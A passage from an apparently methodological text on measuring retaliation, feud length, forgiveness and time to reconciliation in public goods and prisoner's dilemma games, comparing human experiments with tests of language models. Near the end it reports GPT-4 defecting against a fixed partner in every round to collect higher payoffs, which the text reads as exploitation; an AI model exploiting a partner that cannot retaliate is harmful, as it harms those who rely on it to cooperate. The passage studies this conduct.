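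The benchmark also affects whether retaliation can end. Two agents that match the last attack continue forever at the size of the first provocation. Two agents that settle the balance stop after one reply, because A sends 2 points, B sends 2 back and the balance is zero. This works only if both agents start counting from the same attack. Suppose B also counts an earlier attack of 1 point that A leaves out. B replies with 3, and A sends 1 back to settle the balance by its own count. By B's count, A has now sent 1 point too many, so B sends 1 back. They then exchange single points forever, because each counts the other's latest point as unprovoked.

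Richardson considered a related rule, in which each nation reacts to the gap between the other's arms and its own. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that this rule is always stable if keeping arms has any cost. Richardson thought such rivalry had some effect but rejected the rule as a full description because arms races do occur.

Using the original offence as the benchmark limits how large a feud can become, but it requires agreement on how bad the offence was. The free rider in the earlier example gains 12 tokens and leaves each contributor 8 tokens worse off than full cooperation would, 24 in total. If one contributor removes 12 of the free rider's tokens in response, the ratio is 1.5 relative to that contributor's own loss, 0.5 relative to the group's loss, and 1 relative to the free rider's gain. If the free rider then removes 12 of that contributor's tokens, the ratio to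 the previous removal is 1, although under the original-offence benchmark the free rider had no offence to retaliate for.

The last blow is the best default benchmark for measurement. It requires only two moves and no judgement about who started the quarrel, and it fits directly into the growth condition. However, it makes the offender's replies look as legitimate as the victim's. A researcher can find out which benchmark an agent uses by describing histories to it that end in the same blow but differ earlier. For example, the partner could have sent 2 points in total in one history and 10 in another, with 2 in the last round of each. An agent that compares its reply only with the last blow should respond the same way to both, while an agent that keeps a running balance should send up to five times as much in the second.

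## The probability that a feud ends

The damage from a feud depends on the number and size of the punishments. The *termination probability* is the chance that a feud that has reached a given step stops at the next one. It stops if the agent that was just punished doesn't punish back.

The exchange between A and B contained six punishments. The agents answered the first five and A let the sixth pass, so the estimated termination probability is 1/6, or 0.17. If this probability were the same at every step, a chain would contain an average of 1 / (1/6) = 6 punishments. But with only one exchange, any termination probability between 0.004 and 0.52 is reasonably compatible with what A and B did. At 0.52, one chain in 40 would still reach six punishments, and at 0.004, one in 40 would end by the sixth.

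The termination probability, like the loop gain, depends on both agents in a pair. A received three punishments and left one unanswered, a rate of 1/3, while B answered all three that it received. If A punishes first, a feud between two agents with these rates lasts six punishments on average. A feud between two copies of A would average three, and one between two copies of B would never end. Experiments that pair each model with a copy of itself can therefore be a poor guide to how long feuds between different models last.

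### What counts as one feud

Suppose an experimenter records 100 unprovoked punishments. Forty of them lead to at least one retaliation, 24 to at least two, 15 to at least three and 8 to at least four. The log contains 24 feuds if a feud requires at least two retaliations, and 8 if it requires at least four. Fehl and colleagues used the lower threshold, because they counted chains of at least three punishments (the unprovoked one and two retaliations).

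The count also depends on whose punishments belong to the same chain. Suppose X punishes Y, a bystander Z punishes X for it, and X retaliates against Z. If the analyst follows each pair separately, X's punishments of Y and Z both went unanswered, so the termination probability is 2/3. If the analyst treats the whole group as one chain, only the last punishment went unanswered, and the estimate is 1/3. Whole-group chains make sense where allies avenge each other. Engelmann and Nikiforakis mention this possibility when they defend their choice to let revenge carry over between periods, noting that even someone who has eliminated an opponent may face the opponent's friends or family. But whole-group chains can also join unrelated quarrels, and Z in the example wasn't avenging any loss of its own. Pairs are the better default for measuring how agents treat each other.

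Gaps have a similar effect. Suppose A punishes B in rounds 1, 3 and 6, and B punishes A in rounds 2 and 5. Nobody punishes in round 4, and B's punishment in round 5 is a response to A's in round 3. If a quiet round ends a feud, there are two chains, and the termination probability is 2/5. If the analyst allows a gap of one round, all five punishments form one chain, and the estimate falls to 1/5.

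A feud can look finished when it has only paused, as happened in one group in the open-ended treatment of Engelmann and Nikiforakis. By period 18, all four members were contributing their full 20 tokens. In period 19 one of them contributed only 9, and another member sent that player 27 punishment points, the most that the punisher's 27.6 tokens allowed. The low contributor, who had 38.6 tokens, lost 81 and could not retaliate in that period because the rules barred players with negative earnings from punishing anyone. In period 20 everybody contributed 20 tokens again, but the low contributor sent 10 points back, and the two kept feuding until period 24. An analyst who closed every chain at the end of a period would have recorded a single punishment in period 19 and no retaliation.

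The analyst also needs a rule for when a feud starts. In a public goods game, a low contribution can provoke the first punishment, and counting that contribution would make the chain one step longer. Counting from the first punishment avoids having to decide how low a contribution must be before it does harm. For two agents, a workable definition is that a feud starts with the first punishment after a stated number of turns in which neither punished the other. It ends when an agent that could have retaliated lets the same number of turns pass without doing so. The analyst can then repeat the calculation with fewer turns and with more turns to see how much the estimate changes.

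### Restraint and other endings

The record of a feud can end in four ways. An agent may stop, as A did after six punishments. An agent may run out of money, as B would have done if both had started with 20 tokens. A cap may make further punishment impossible or pointless, for example when the target has already lost all it can. Or the game may end while the agents are still retaliating. Only the first is evidence of restraint, and the other three are cases of *censoring*, the loss of information when observation stops before a feud has ended.

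The calculation should therefore leave out punishments that the target had no chance to answer. For chains that have reached *k* punishments,

*h*(*k*) = chains in which the target could have replied but didn't / chains in which the target could have replied.

Multiplying the chances of continuing gives the *survival curve*, the estimated share of chains that go on past the *k*th punishment:

*S*(*k*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*k*)).

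Here is the calculation for the 100 punishments in the earlier example, now with the reasons why chains ended:

| Punishments so far | Chains | Target could not reply | Target could reply | Target chose not to | Termination probability | Share continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 24 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
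| 4 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

If the analyst counted every ending as a decision to stop, only 4% of chains would appear to continue past the fifth punishment, instead of 13%. Agents would also appear more likely to stop as a feud went on, with the termination probability rising from 0.38 at the third punishment to 0.50 at the fifth, when it actually falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

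A single pooled figure also depends on the minimum length of a feud. Over all five rows, targets let 80 of 171 punishments pass, or 0.47. With a minimum of two retaliations, only the last three rows count, and the figure is 8 / 35 = 0.23. With a minimum of four, it is 1 / 5 = 0.20. Reporting the whole column avoids having to choose a minimum.

The correction assumes that the interrupted chains would have continued like the others. This is doubtful when chains are interrupted because tokens run out, since the harshest feuds use up tokens fastest and their participants may have been the least willing to stop. If so, the survival curve would fall too quickly even after the correction. Ending the game at random avoids this problem because it interrupts mild and harsh feuds equally often.

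### Five stages and a discount for patience

Denant-Boemont and colleagues ran a treatment with five punishment stages per period, in which everyone could see who had punished whom. They describe two quarrels in detail. In one, player A contributed 12 tokens and player D none. A sent D 5 points, D sent 1 back, and then A sent 3, D sent 2 and A sent 2. In the other, the two players exchanged 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2 points. Both quarrels were still going in the last stage. Treating the end of the period as a decision to stop gives a termination probability of 2/10. With the correction it is 0/8, because the players had eight chances to let a punishment pass and used none. The paper presents these quarrels as examples of escalating retaliation, so they can't be taken as typical, but they show that five stages were too few to observe how such feuds end.

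The price of punishment in this experiment makes the stages even harder to interpret. The first two points that a player sent to the same target in a stage cost 1 token each, the next two 2 tokens each, the next two 3, and so on. The count restarted in every stage, so ten points cost 30 tokens in a single stage but only 10 tokens at two per stage over five stages.

This discount can make the log look like a feud when nobody is retaliating. Suppose two players each decide at the start to send the other 10 points, and spread them over all five stages to save money. An analyst who links each punishment to the one before it would find retaliation at every opportunity and a termination probability of 0, even though neither player responded to anything. Denant-Boemont and colleagues note the possible saving, but point out that total punishment was lower in their treatments with two punishment stages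 than in the one with a single stage. That is a good reason to doubt that the discount increased the amount of punishment, but the discount could still have changed the timing, which affects the termination probability.

Players also had a reason to wait for the last stage, when nobody could retaliate. It is unclear how many did so, because the paper's text and table do not match. The text describes small declines in punishment from stage to stage and then a large increase in the last one. In the table, average punishment is highest in the first stage, at 1.62 points per player, and between 0.53 and 0.77 in the others. The figures match the text if the table lists the stages in reverse. In that case, 39% of all punishment came in the last stage, and the analyst would have to treat every chain that includes last-stage punishment as censored, because the target could not retaliate.

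Nicklisch and Wolff (2010), in *Cooperation norms in multiple-stage punishment*, removed the discount by basing the price on all the points a player had sent to the same target in the period. Players first paid a small fee to announce whom they wanted to punish, then chose the number of points. New stages followed until nobody made an announcement. Groups changed after every period, which kept each feud within one period but also cut off any revenge players would have taken later. A constant price per point, as in Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment, removes the discount more simply.

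### Thirty periods with no limit on stages

Engelmann and Nikiforakis come closest to letting people feud for as long as they like. In their open-ended treatment, ten groups played for 30 periods, and each period could have up to 34 punishment stages before the tokens were bound to run out. Players sent an average of 0.54 points in the first punishment stage of a period and 0.38 in all later stages together. Punishment in the first stage was mostly aimed at low contributors, while punishment in later stages was often retaliation.

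These numbers are not enough to calculate the probability that a feud ends, which would require knowing how many chains reached each step. If punishment shrank by the same factor from each stage to the next, a factor of 0.41 would produce this ratio, since 0.41 / (1 − 0.41) and 0.38 / 0.54 are both about 0.7. But a factor of 0.41 could mean that 59% of punishments go unanswered, that players answer all of them with less than half the points, or something in between. The division into early and late stages is also imperfect. The 10 points that the low contributor sent in period 20 were revenge, but revenge taken at the start of a new period adds to the first figure.

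Between the first and second halves of the experiment, punishment fell by about 70% in the treatment with one punishment stage and by about 25% in the open-ended one. The averages hide large differences between groups. The two groups that feuded carried out most of the later punishments, with peaks in periods 20 to 23, so a termination probability pooled over all ten groups would mostly describe those two.

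### Taking until nothing is left

Long feuds were much more common in a two-player game that Bolle, Tan and Zizzo designed for *Vendettas* (2014). Each player starts with some probability of winning a single prize. The players take turns, and on each turn a player can either take a fixed block of probability from the other or do nothing. Part of each block is lost, and the taker gets the rest. The game ends when both players decline to take any more or when no more can be taken.

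For example, suppose each player starts with a 40% chance of winning, a block is 10 percentage points, and half of each block taken disappears. After one taking move, the players have 45% and 30%, and after the reply they have 35% each. Each exchange lowers both players' chances by 5 points. After 14 taking moves they have 5% each, neither has a full block left, and the chance that nobody wins the prize has risen from 20% to 90%.

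In the real experiment, players reached the worst possible outcome in about two thirds of cases. The working paper by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2010), also called *Vendettas*, gives a range of 60% to 80%. In the example with 14 moves, two thirds of feuds would reach the end if the termination probability were about 3% per move. In *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality*, Sugden and Wang (2020), who adapted the game to study reactions to unfair procedures, note that in many cases players went on until they could take no more. An analyst who recorded these feuds as ended would count the most destructive pairs as having chosen to stop.

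Self-interest alone doesn't explain the taking, because selfish players who thought ahead would cooperate in this game, as Bolle and Tan (2021) point out in *Behavioral types of the dark side*. Large losses also occurred when an aggressor gained nothing immediately from taking. Players who took more also reported more anger, and repeated play reduced the taking only slightly, which suggests that they weren't simply mistaken about how their opponents would react. However, Bolle and colleagues found that cooling-off periods reduced aggression. An experiment that forces players to respond at once may therefore underestimate how often feuds would end in settings where players can wait.

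Differences between the games probably explain much of the gap between two thirds of pairs and two groups in ten. In the vendetta game, players could only take or refrain from taking, and taking could raise their own chance of winning. A public goods game offers other activities, and punishment costs the punisher money. Bolle and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could calculate the probability that a vendetta ends at each step.

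### Why the probability can fall when nobody changes

Feuds often seem to become harder to stop the longer they last. A falling termination probability looks like evidence that the participants are becoming more stubborn, but a mixed population produces the same pattern without anyone changing. Suppose that in half of all pairs, each punishment has a 50% chance of going unanswered, while in the other half the chance is 10%. Neither chance ever changes:

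| Punishments so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination probability over all surviving chains | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Share of surviving chains from stubborn pairs | 50% | 64% | 76% | 85% | 91% |

The probability that a feud ends falls because the conciliatory pairs end their feuds first. By the fifth punishment, nine in ten of the remaining chains come from stubborn pairs, so the estimate is close to the stubborn pairs' 10%.

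People do seem to differ in this way. In *Clash of the Temperaments*, Bolle and Tan (2017) sorted participants in the vendetta game into four types. The "Sharks" (53%) demanded more than the share that selfish, far-sighted players would settle on. Another 27% stuck to that share, 17% did so unless their opponent was greedy, in which case they punished the greed, and 3% asked for less. The Sharks earned the least and the undemanding 3% earned the most. However, everyone except the Sharks became greedier as a game went on. A falling termination probability among people could therefore come from both the early exit of peaceful pairs and a real change in those who remain.

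Language models make it easier to separate the two. An experimenter can start hundreds of feuds between copies of the same two models and calculate a curve for that pair, which removes the differences between models. Some differences between runs would remain. If an agent describes its partner as hostile in its early reasoning and that text stays in its context, it may be more stubborn for the rest of the run than a copy that began more charitably. To check for this, the experimenter could give fresh copies the same history of punishments without the earlier reasoning and see whether they stop more often.

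### Feuds that never start

Feuds may be rare because agents forgive easily, or because they expect fierce retaliation and avoid the first punishment. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, studied this in a ten-period public goods game in which players' actions determined the number of punishment stages. They found that participants recognised the danger of feuds and used strategies that prevented them. When feuds could span several periods, players punished free riders much less, and both cooperation and earnings gradually fell below those in a game where nobody could avenge a punishment.

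Avoiding feuds had a cost, but its size is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Feuds in the Laboratory?* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2008), reported that total earnings did not differ significantly between the treatment with feuds and the treatments without them. The low number of feuds is little evidence of how the players would have behaved once in one.

Suppose players free ride 100 times in each of two games. In the first game, players punish 40 of these acts, and 20 of the punishments lead to feuds. In the second, they punish only 5, and 4 of the punishments lead to feuds. The second game has a fifth as many feuds, but its punishments lead to feuds 80% of the time, compared with 50% in the first. If players in the second game punished more often, the number of feuds could rise sharply.

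The players who punish despite the risk are also unlikely to be typical. They may be unusually determined, which would make the observed feuds longer than average, or they may have chosen targets who seemed unlikely to retaliate, which would make the feuds shorter. An analyst therefore can't predict the direction of the error. The experimenter can avoid this problem by starting the feuds at random.

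Punishing at random creates another problem, because the target has usually done nothing to deserve it. Nikiforakis and colleagues studied groups whose members earned different amounts from the shared account, so more than one rule for a fair contribution was plausible. Punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment in these groups. An experimenter should therefore start some feuds by punishing a clear free rider and others by punishing a full contributor, and report the two termination probabilities separately.

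### The game required

A good measurement needs five features together:

| Feature | Problem without it |
|---|---|
| Punishment stages that continue until nobody punishes | The last stage cuts off feuds that are still going |
| Identities that stay fixed | Agents cannot aim retaliation at the right target in a later round |
| Budgets large enough for a long feud | Running out of money looks like restraint |
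| An end that the agents can't predict | Agents save punishment for a moment when nobody can reply |
| First punishments that the experimenter assigns at random | Only feuds that somebody dared to start appear in the log |

A small chance of stopping after each turn reconciles the first and fourth features, which seem to conflict because no experiment can run for ever. If the termination probability is 1/6 and the game has a 5% chance of ending after each punishment, the game cuts off about 24% of feuds. With a 1% chance, it cuts off about 6%. The survival curve can correct for these interruptions in both cases because they are random.

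Each agent's budget should be large enough to last through a long feud but small enough that each loss matters. Two agents that keep sending each other 6 points each lose 24 tokens for every pair of punishments, 6 from sending and 18 from receiving, so a feud of 40 punishments would cost each agent 480 tokens. But an agent with a very large budget may treat the loss of 18 tokens as trivial and feud more freely than it otherwise would. Giving the agents new tokens every turn meets both requirements.

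Measuring long feuds also requires many provocations. In the table of 100 punishments, about 16% of chains would reach a fifth punishment without interruptions. An experimenter would have to start about 625 feuds to observe 100 decisions at that step, which would give the estimated termination probability a standard error of about 0.04. Recruiting enough students would be expensive, but language models could play all the games in a reasonable time.

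None of the language-model experiments discussed here has these features. Teo's agents could not tell who had punished them, and they knew the game would end after ten rounds. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) also uses groups of four, ten announced rounds and a single punishment stage per round. Its prompt gives each agent the sole objective of maximising its own score, so an agent has no reason to give up points to punish another in the last round. The three-agent public goods games in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also have an announced end after ten rounds.

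Some models may rarely start a feud. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote the reasoning of an agent that noticed nobody had assigned any punishments, described this as "mutual support without retaliation", and decided to reward every member equally. Adding more stages to a game between such agents would yield no feuds to measure unless the experimenter started them.

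## Forgiveness and the time to reconciliation

Experiments use the word "forgiveness" for several steps on the way back to cooperation. An injured agent *forgives* if it cooperates immediately after the provocation. If it retaliates instead, it may later *relent* and return to cooperation. The two agents are *reconciled* only once both are cooperating again, which may never happen even if they stop punishing each other.

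In the following game, B defects in round 2 after a round of mutual cooperation:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **B** | C | D | D | C | D | C | C | C |

The *forgiveness rate* is the fraction of provocations that the injured agent answers with cooperation, counting only those it had a chance to answer. B exploits A in rounds 2, 3 and 5, and A cooperates after the first and third, so its forgiveness rate is 2/3. B's rate is 0, because it answers A's only defection with a defection of its own. Each agent retaliates once and then goes back to cooperating, A in round 5 and B in round 6. Mutual cooperation returns in round 6, four rounds after the first defection, so the time to reconciliation is 4.

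Common strategies differ in whether they forgive and whether they relent. Tit-for-tat never forgives but relents as soon as its partner cooperates, and grim does neither. A player who ignores single defections but defects for good after two in a row often forgives but never relents.

### Two scores with the same information

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 standard strategies. They define a forgiven defection as cooperation in the turn immediately after the opponent defects, and retaliation as defection in that turn. Every defection that has a next turn is therefore either forgiven or retaliated against. If both scores are shares of the same defections,

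retaliation rate = 1 − forgiveness rate.

A player that forgives 30% of defections retaliates against the other 70%, so reporting the retaliation rate as well as the forgiveness rate adds no information and makes one trait look like two.

The scores in their appendix do not follow this rule. A random player scores 43.3 for forgiveness and 37.6 for retaliation, which add up to 80.9 instead of 100. Always-cooperate scores 0 for both. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which differs from tit-for-tat only in its opening defection, scores 100 for forgiveness and 0 for retaliation, while ordinary tit-for-tat scores 0 for forgiveness and 100 for retaliation. The calculation must have differed from the definitions or contained an error. The appendix also covers only standard strategies, so it gives no forgiveness rate for the language models that the paper describes as generous.

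The definition also ignores the player's own last move. A strategy that defects only after being exploited will alternate between cooperating and defecting against an opponent that always defects, because it cooperates again once both players have defected. It cooperates after half of its opponent's defections, which gives a forgiveness rate of 50%, even though it retaliated every time it was exploited. Counting only rounds in which the player itself had cooperated gives the correct rate of 0.

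Singh and colleagues also report how many "rounds to recover" players needed after an opponent changed strategy mid-game. The averages were 5.4 rounds for ten human participants and 3.7 for the best language model. They do not define recovery, and they give figures of 3.2 and 2.1 rounds for opponents that never changed strategy, where there was nothing to recover from. They also describe the models as slower to adapt than people in the introduction but faster in the results section.

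Even with a clear definition, this would not measure reconciliation. If an opponent switches from cooperating to always defecting, it is sensible to stop cooperating, and a player that quickly returned to its old cooperation rate would be exploited for the rest of the game. A better test would have the opponent defect once and then cooperate again.

### Calculating the time from two strategies

If both players use memory-one strategies, their probabilities are enough to calculate the average time to reconciliation. Suppose two copies of the same agent are cooperating and one defects by mistake. Three probabilities matter from then on:

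- *q*, the chance that an agent cooperates after its partner exploited it (CD);
- *r*, the chance that it cooperates after exploiting its partner (DC);
- *d*, the chance that it cooperates after both defected (DD).

In the next round, both cooperate with probability *qr* and the conflict is over. Both defect with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). Otherwise exactly one of them defects again. Let *T*₁ be the average number of rounds until mutual cooperation after a round in which one agent defected, and *T*₂ the average after a round in which both did. Each average is one round plus the average time still needed from wherever that round leads:

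*T*₁ = 1 + [*q*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *q*)] × *T*₁ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) × *T*₂

*T*₂ = 1 + 2*d*(1 − *d*) × *T*₁ + (1 − *d*)² × *T*₂

This is a first-passage calculation, which gives the time until a process first reaches a chosen state. For generous tit-for-tat, *q* and *d* are 1/3 and *r* is 1, which gives 3 rounds. For ordinary tit-for-tat, *q* is 0 and *r* is 1, so the first equation becomes *T*₁ = 1 + *T*₁. This has no solution because the two players take turns defecting forever.

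Pal and colleagues asked five models for a move 50 times after each outcome, as described earlier. Llama 3.3 cooperated 13 times after being exploited, 49 times after exploiting its partner and 28 times after mutual defection, so *q* = 0.26, *r* = 0.98 and *d* = 0.56. Its equations are

*T*₁ = 1 + 0.7304 × *T*₁ + 0.0148 × *T*₂

*T*₂ = 1 + 0.4928 × *T*₁ + 0.1936 × *T*₂,

and the solution is *T*₁ = 3.9 and *T*₂ = 3.6. The same calculation for all five models gives these results for two copies after one defection:

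| Model | *q* | *r* | *d* | Average rounds to mutual cooperation | Reconciled within 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | 3.2 | over 99% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 3.9 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 9.5 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | never | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | never | 0% |

The forgiveness rate, *q*, predicts these times poorly. Llama is the only model that ever forgave, but two copies of GPT-5 reconcile sooner. When one copy of GPT-5 exploits the other, the exploited copy always retaliates in the next round, and 46% of the time the offender defects again in that round. When both defect, they then cooperate, because GPT-5 always did so after mutual defection.

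#### Taking turns for ever

Claude's answers match a strategy called Forgiver, which cooperates after every outcome except being exploited. After a single mistake, two copies of this strategy take turns defecting forever, as two tit-for-tat players do.

The offender's willingness to cooperate is what keeps this going. If it sometimes defected again, both copies would defect in the same round and then both return to cooperation. With *q* = 0 and *d* = 1, the average time is

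*T*₁ = 1 + 1 / (1 − *r*),

which is 2 rounds if the offender always defects again, 3 if it does so half the time, and infinite if it never does.

Pal and colleagues note that Forgiver comes from earlier research, including work on a version of the game in which players take turns. In that version, the strategy recovers from a mistake after one retaliation. If A defects by mistake, B retaliates on its turn. A then sees that both players' latest moves were defections, so it cooperates, and B does the same. Agents that share a server or a calendar will often act in turn, so a result from simultaneous moves may not apply to them.

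Pairs that never return to mutual cooperation can also lose very different numbers of points. Two copies of Claude that take turns defecting each average 2.5 points per round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Two copies of GPT-4o defect in every round after the first mistake and earn 1 point each per round.

#### Different partners

When two different models play, the injured agent's *q* comes from one model and the offender's *r* from the other, and the time also depends on who defected first. The average numbers of rounds are:

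| First to defect | Against Claude | Against Gemini | Against GPT-5 | Against Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | never | 5.9 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| **Gemini** | 4.9 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| **GPT-5** | 4.3 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| **Llama** | 7.5 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

Claude never reconciles with a copy of itself but reconciles with three of the other models in eight rounds or fewer. Gemini takes about half as long to reconcile with Claude as with another Gemini. Llama reconciles fastest with a copy of itself and takes more than twice as long with Gemini. Time to reconciliation therefore depends on both models in a pair, and an experimenter who tested each model only against itself would rank Claude at the bottom alongside GPT-4o.

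A single agent can still prevent reconciliation. GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, so it reconciles with none of the five and is missing from the table. Chimpanzees also differ in how readily they reconcile. Webb (2014) analysed more than 2,000 observations from two groups and found that these individual differences were stable, even after accounting for circumstances such as the relationship between the opponents. Reporting the full table along with each agent's average over a fixed set of partners would show how reconciliation varies between pairs and between individual agents.

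### How far to trust the calculated times

The calculation assumes that the game has no end, that no agent makes another mistake, and that each agent looks only at the last round and keeps the same probabilities throughout. It also assumes that models respond to a history they are told about as they would to one they have played.

Pal and colleagues' data allow a test of the assumption about memory, because they also described two past rounds to each model. Repeating the first-passage calculation with those answers, for two copies that had been cooperating before the mistake, changes the picture considerably:

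| Model | Rounds needed, one past round described | Rounds needed, two past rounds described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | never |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never | never |
| GPT-4o | never | never |

Llama becomes the quickest to recover because it forgave a first exploitation 38 times out of 50 when the visible history showed that the round before had been peaceful. Gemini stops recovering because it never cooperated after mutual defection if the round before that had also involved a defection. Claude's copies no longer defect strictly in turn. Both defect in every second round, and in the rounds between, one cooperates and the other exploits it.

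These figures may be flawed because the prompt, as printed, contains an error. Its line about the last round gives the partner's payoff as equal to the model's own, which is wrong whenever only one of them defected. This may be a misprint in the paper, but if the models saw it, it could have affected their answers.

The probabilities are also uncertain because each comes from only 50 answers. Llama's true forgiveness rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%, which would mean an average time to reconciliation of 2.6 to 6.3 rounds. Claude's 0 out of 50 is compatible with a rate of up to 7%. At that rate, two copies of Claude would reconcile after 14 rounds on average, so the data don't establish that they never would.

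A small change to the prompt can affect results more than sampling error does. When Pal and colleagues added that the interaction would end with probability 0.01 after each round, Llama stopped cooperating after any defection, so two copies would never reconcile. GPT-4o changed in the opposite direction, sometimes cooperating after mutual defection. The paper gives conflicting rates for this, 34% and 82%, which imply average times to reconciliation of 13.5 and 2.9 rounds.

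All five models now have successors, so the times are best read as an illustration of the method. An experimenter could repeat it on a current model with a few hundred short questions.

### How people respond when moves can go wrong

The best evidence on forgiveness in people comes from games in which the computer sometimes reverses a move. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), recruited 384 participants at Harvard for repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's, so they could not be sure whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

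In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, cooperating took 2 points from a player and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the treatment. They measured how often a player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection, which they call leniency and we call forgiveness. They also measured how often a player who had cooperated, been exploited and then defected went back to cooperating. They call this forgiveness, but we call it relenting.

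| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Forgave the first defection | Relented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1/8 | 29% | 15% |
| 4 points | 1/8 | 63% | 18% |
| 5 points | 1/8 | 67% | 33% |
| 8 points | 1/8 | 66% | 32% |
| 8 points | 1/16 | 77% | 47% |
| 8 points | none | 42% | 19% |

Forgiveness and relenting respond to different conditions, which a single combined rate would have hidden. Raising the benefit from 3 to 4 points more than doubled forgiveness but barely changed relenting, which rose only when the benefit reached 5 points.

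People forgave much more when accidents were possible, and many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. A rough calculation suggests that they were often right to. In the treatment with the 8-point benefit and an error rate of 1/8, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 23% of players always tried to defect and 77% used broadly cooperative strategies. If the cooperative players always mean to cooperate until provoked, the chance that a partner's defection in round 1 was an accident is only 32%. If the partner cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 2, the chance that the defection was an accident is 77%. A memory-one strategy, which depends only on the previous round, treats the two defections alike. In the treatments with errors, 65% of participants appeared to use strategies that looked further back than one round, compared with 28% in games without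 errors.

The common strategies included tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a partner can defect every other round without being punished. Tit-for-tat did badly because it retaliates after a single defection, and errors kept setting off alternating retaliation between two players using it. As a result, when the benefit was 4 points or more, a player facing tit-for-tat did better by always cooperating than by using tit-for-tat too.

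The relenting rate counts every round after a player's own defection as a new opportunity to relent, so a player who retaliates and then defects for five more rounds contributes five refusals, while one who relents at once contributes a single success. The rate also combines cases in which the partner had already returned to cooperation with cases in which the partner was still defecting. Splitting it by the partner's last move would distinguish players who follow a partner back to cooperation from those who return first.

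In a companion study, the same researchers concluded that forgiving and relenting in these games had more to do with strategy than with concern for others. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

In an early test of forgiveness in a language model, Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine (*Playing repeated games with large language models*, 2025). GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and never again. The researchers also changed the order and names of the options and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. Joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two versions.

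GPT-4 may have been exploiting a partner that couldn't retaliate, rather than being unforgiving, as Akata and colleagues describe it. The partner's moves were fixed. It defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, whatever GPT-4 did. Each player earned 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10. GPT-4 earned nothing in the first round and 10 in each of the others, for a total of 90, while forgiving its partner would have earned it 72. A grudge and exploitation would have produced the same moves, so the result doesn't show which one explains GPT-4's behavior.

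A further test suggests that GPT-4 defects to exploit the other player rather than to retaliate. When the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected from the start, before it had anything to retaliate for, a strategy that earns 95 points.

GPT-4 cooperated again once the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes. People react to possible errors in the same way, although in this experiment cooperation still earned less than continued defection. This statement may have changed how GPT-4 interpreted the defection, or it may only have hinted that forgiveness was the expected answer. Testing another statement of similar length, such as one saying that the other player never makes mistakes, would help to separate these explanations.

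### Comparing a conflict with a quiet day

Agents that often cooperate will sometimes do so soon after a conflict by chance. Primatologists had the same problem when they began to study whether monkeys and apes make up after fights. In the first such study of chimpanzees, at Arnhem Zoo in the 1970s, about 30% of an animal's friendly contacts in the five minutes after a fight were with its former opponent. Random choice among 19 group members would have given about 5%. But Preuschoft, Wang and colleagues (2002) point out in *Reconciliation in Captive Chimpanzees* that animals that often fight may also spend more time together in general, so the high figure could reflect an ordinary preference for each other's company.

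In *Reconciliation and redirected affection in rhesus monkeys*, de Waal and Yoshihara (1983) used matched control periods to study 350 aggressive incidents in a group of 41 animals. They found that former opponents were more likely to make contact after a fight than in the control periods.

Preuschoft and colleagues applied the method to 16 chimpanzees. After a fight, an observer followed one of the participants for 15 minutes and noted when it first had friendly contact with its opponent, such as a kiss, an embrace or grooming. On the next suitable day, at the same time, the observer followed the same animal for another 15 minutes, provided that it had not just been in a fight. A pair counted as "attracted" if contact came earlier after the fight than in the control period, "dispersed" if it came later, and "neutral" if there was no difference or no contact in either. The measure is

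conciliatory tendency = 100 × (attracted pairs − dispersed pairs) / all pairs.

If 60 of 100 pairs are attracted, 15 dispersed and 25 neutral, the conciliatory tendency is (60 − 15) / 100, or 45%. Subtracting the dispersed pairs corrects for contacts that would have come early by chance. The chimpanzees averaged 41%, with 58% among adult females and 19% between adult and immature males.

#### Matched controls for agents

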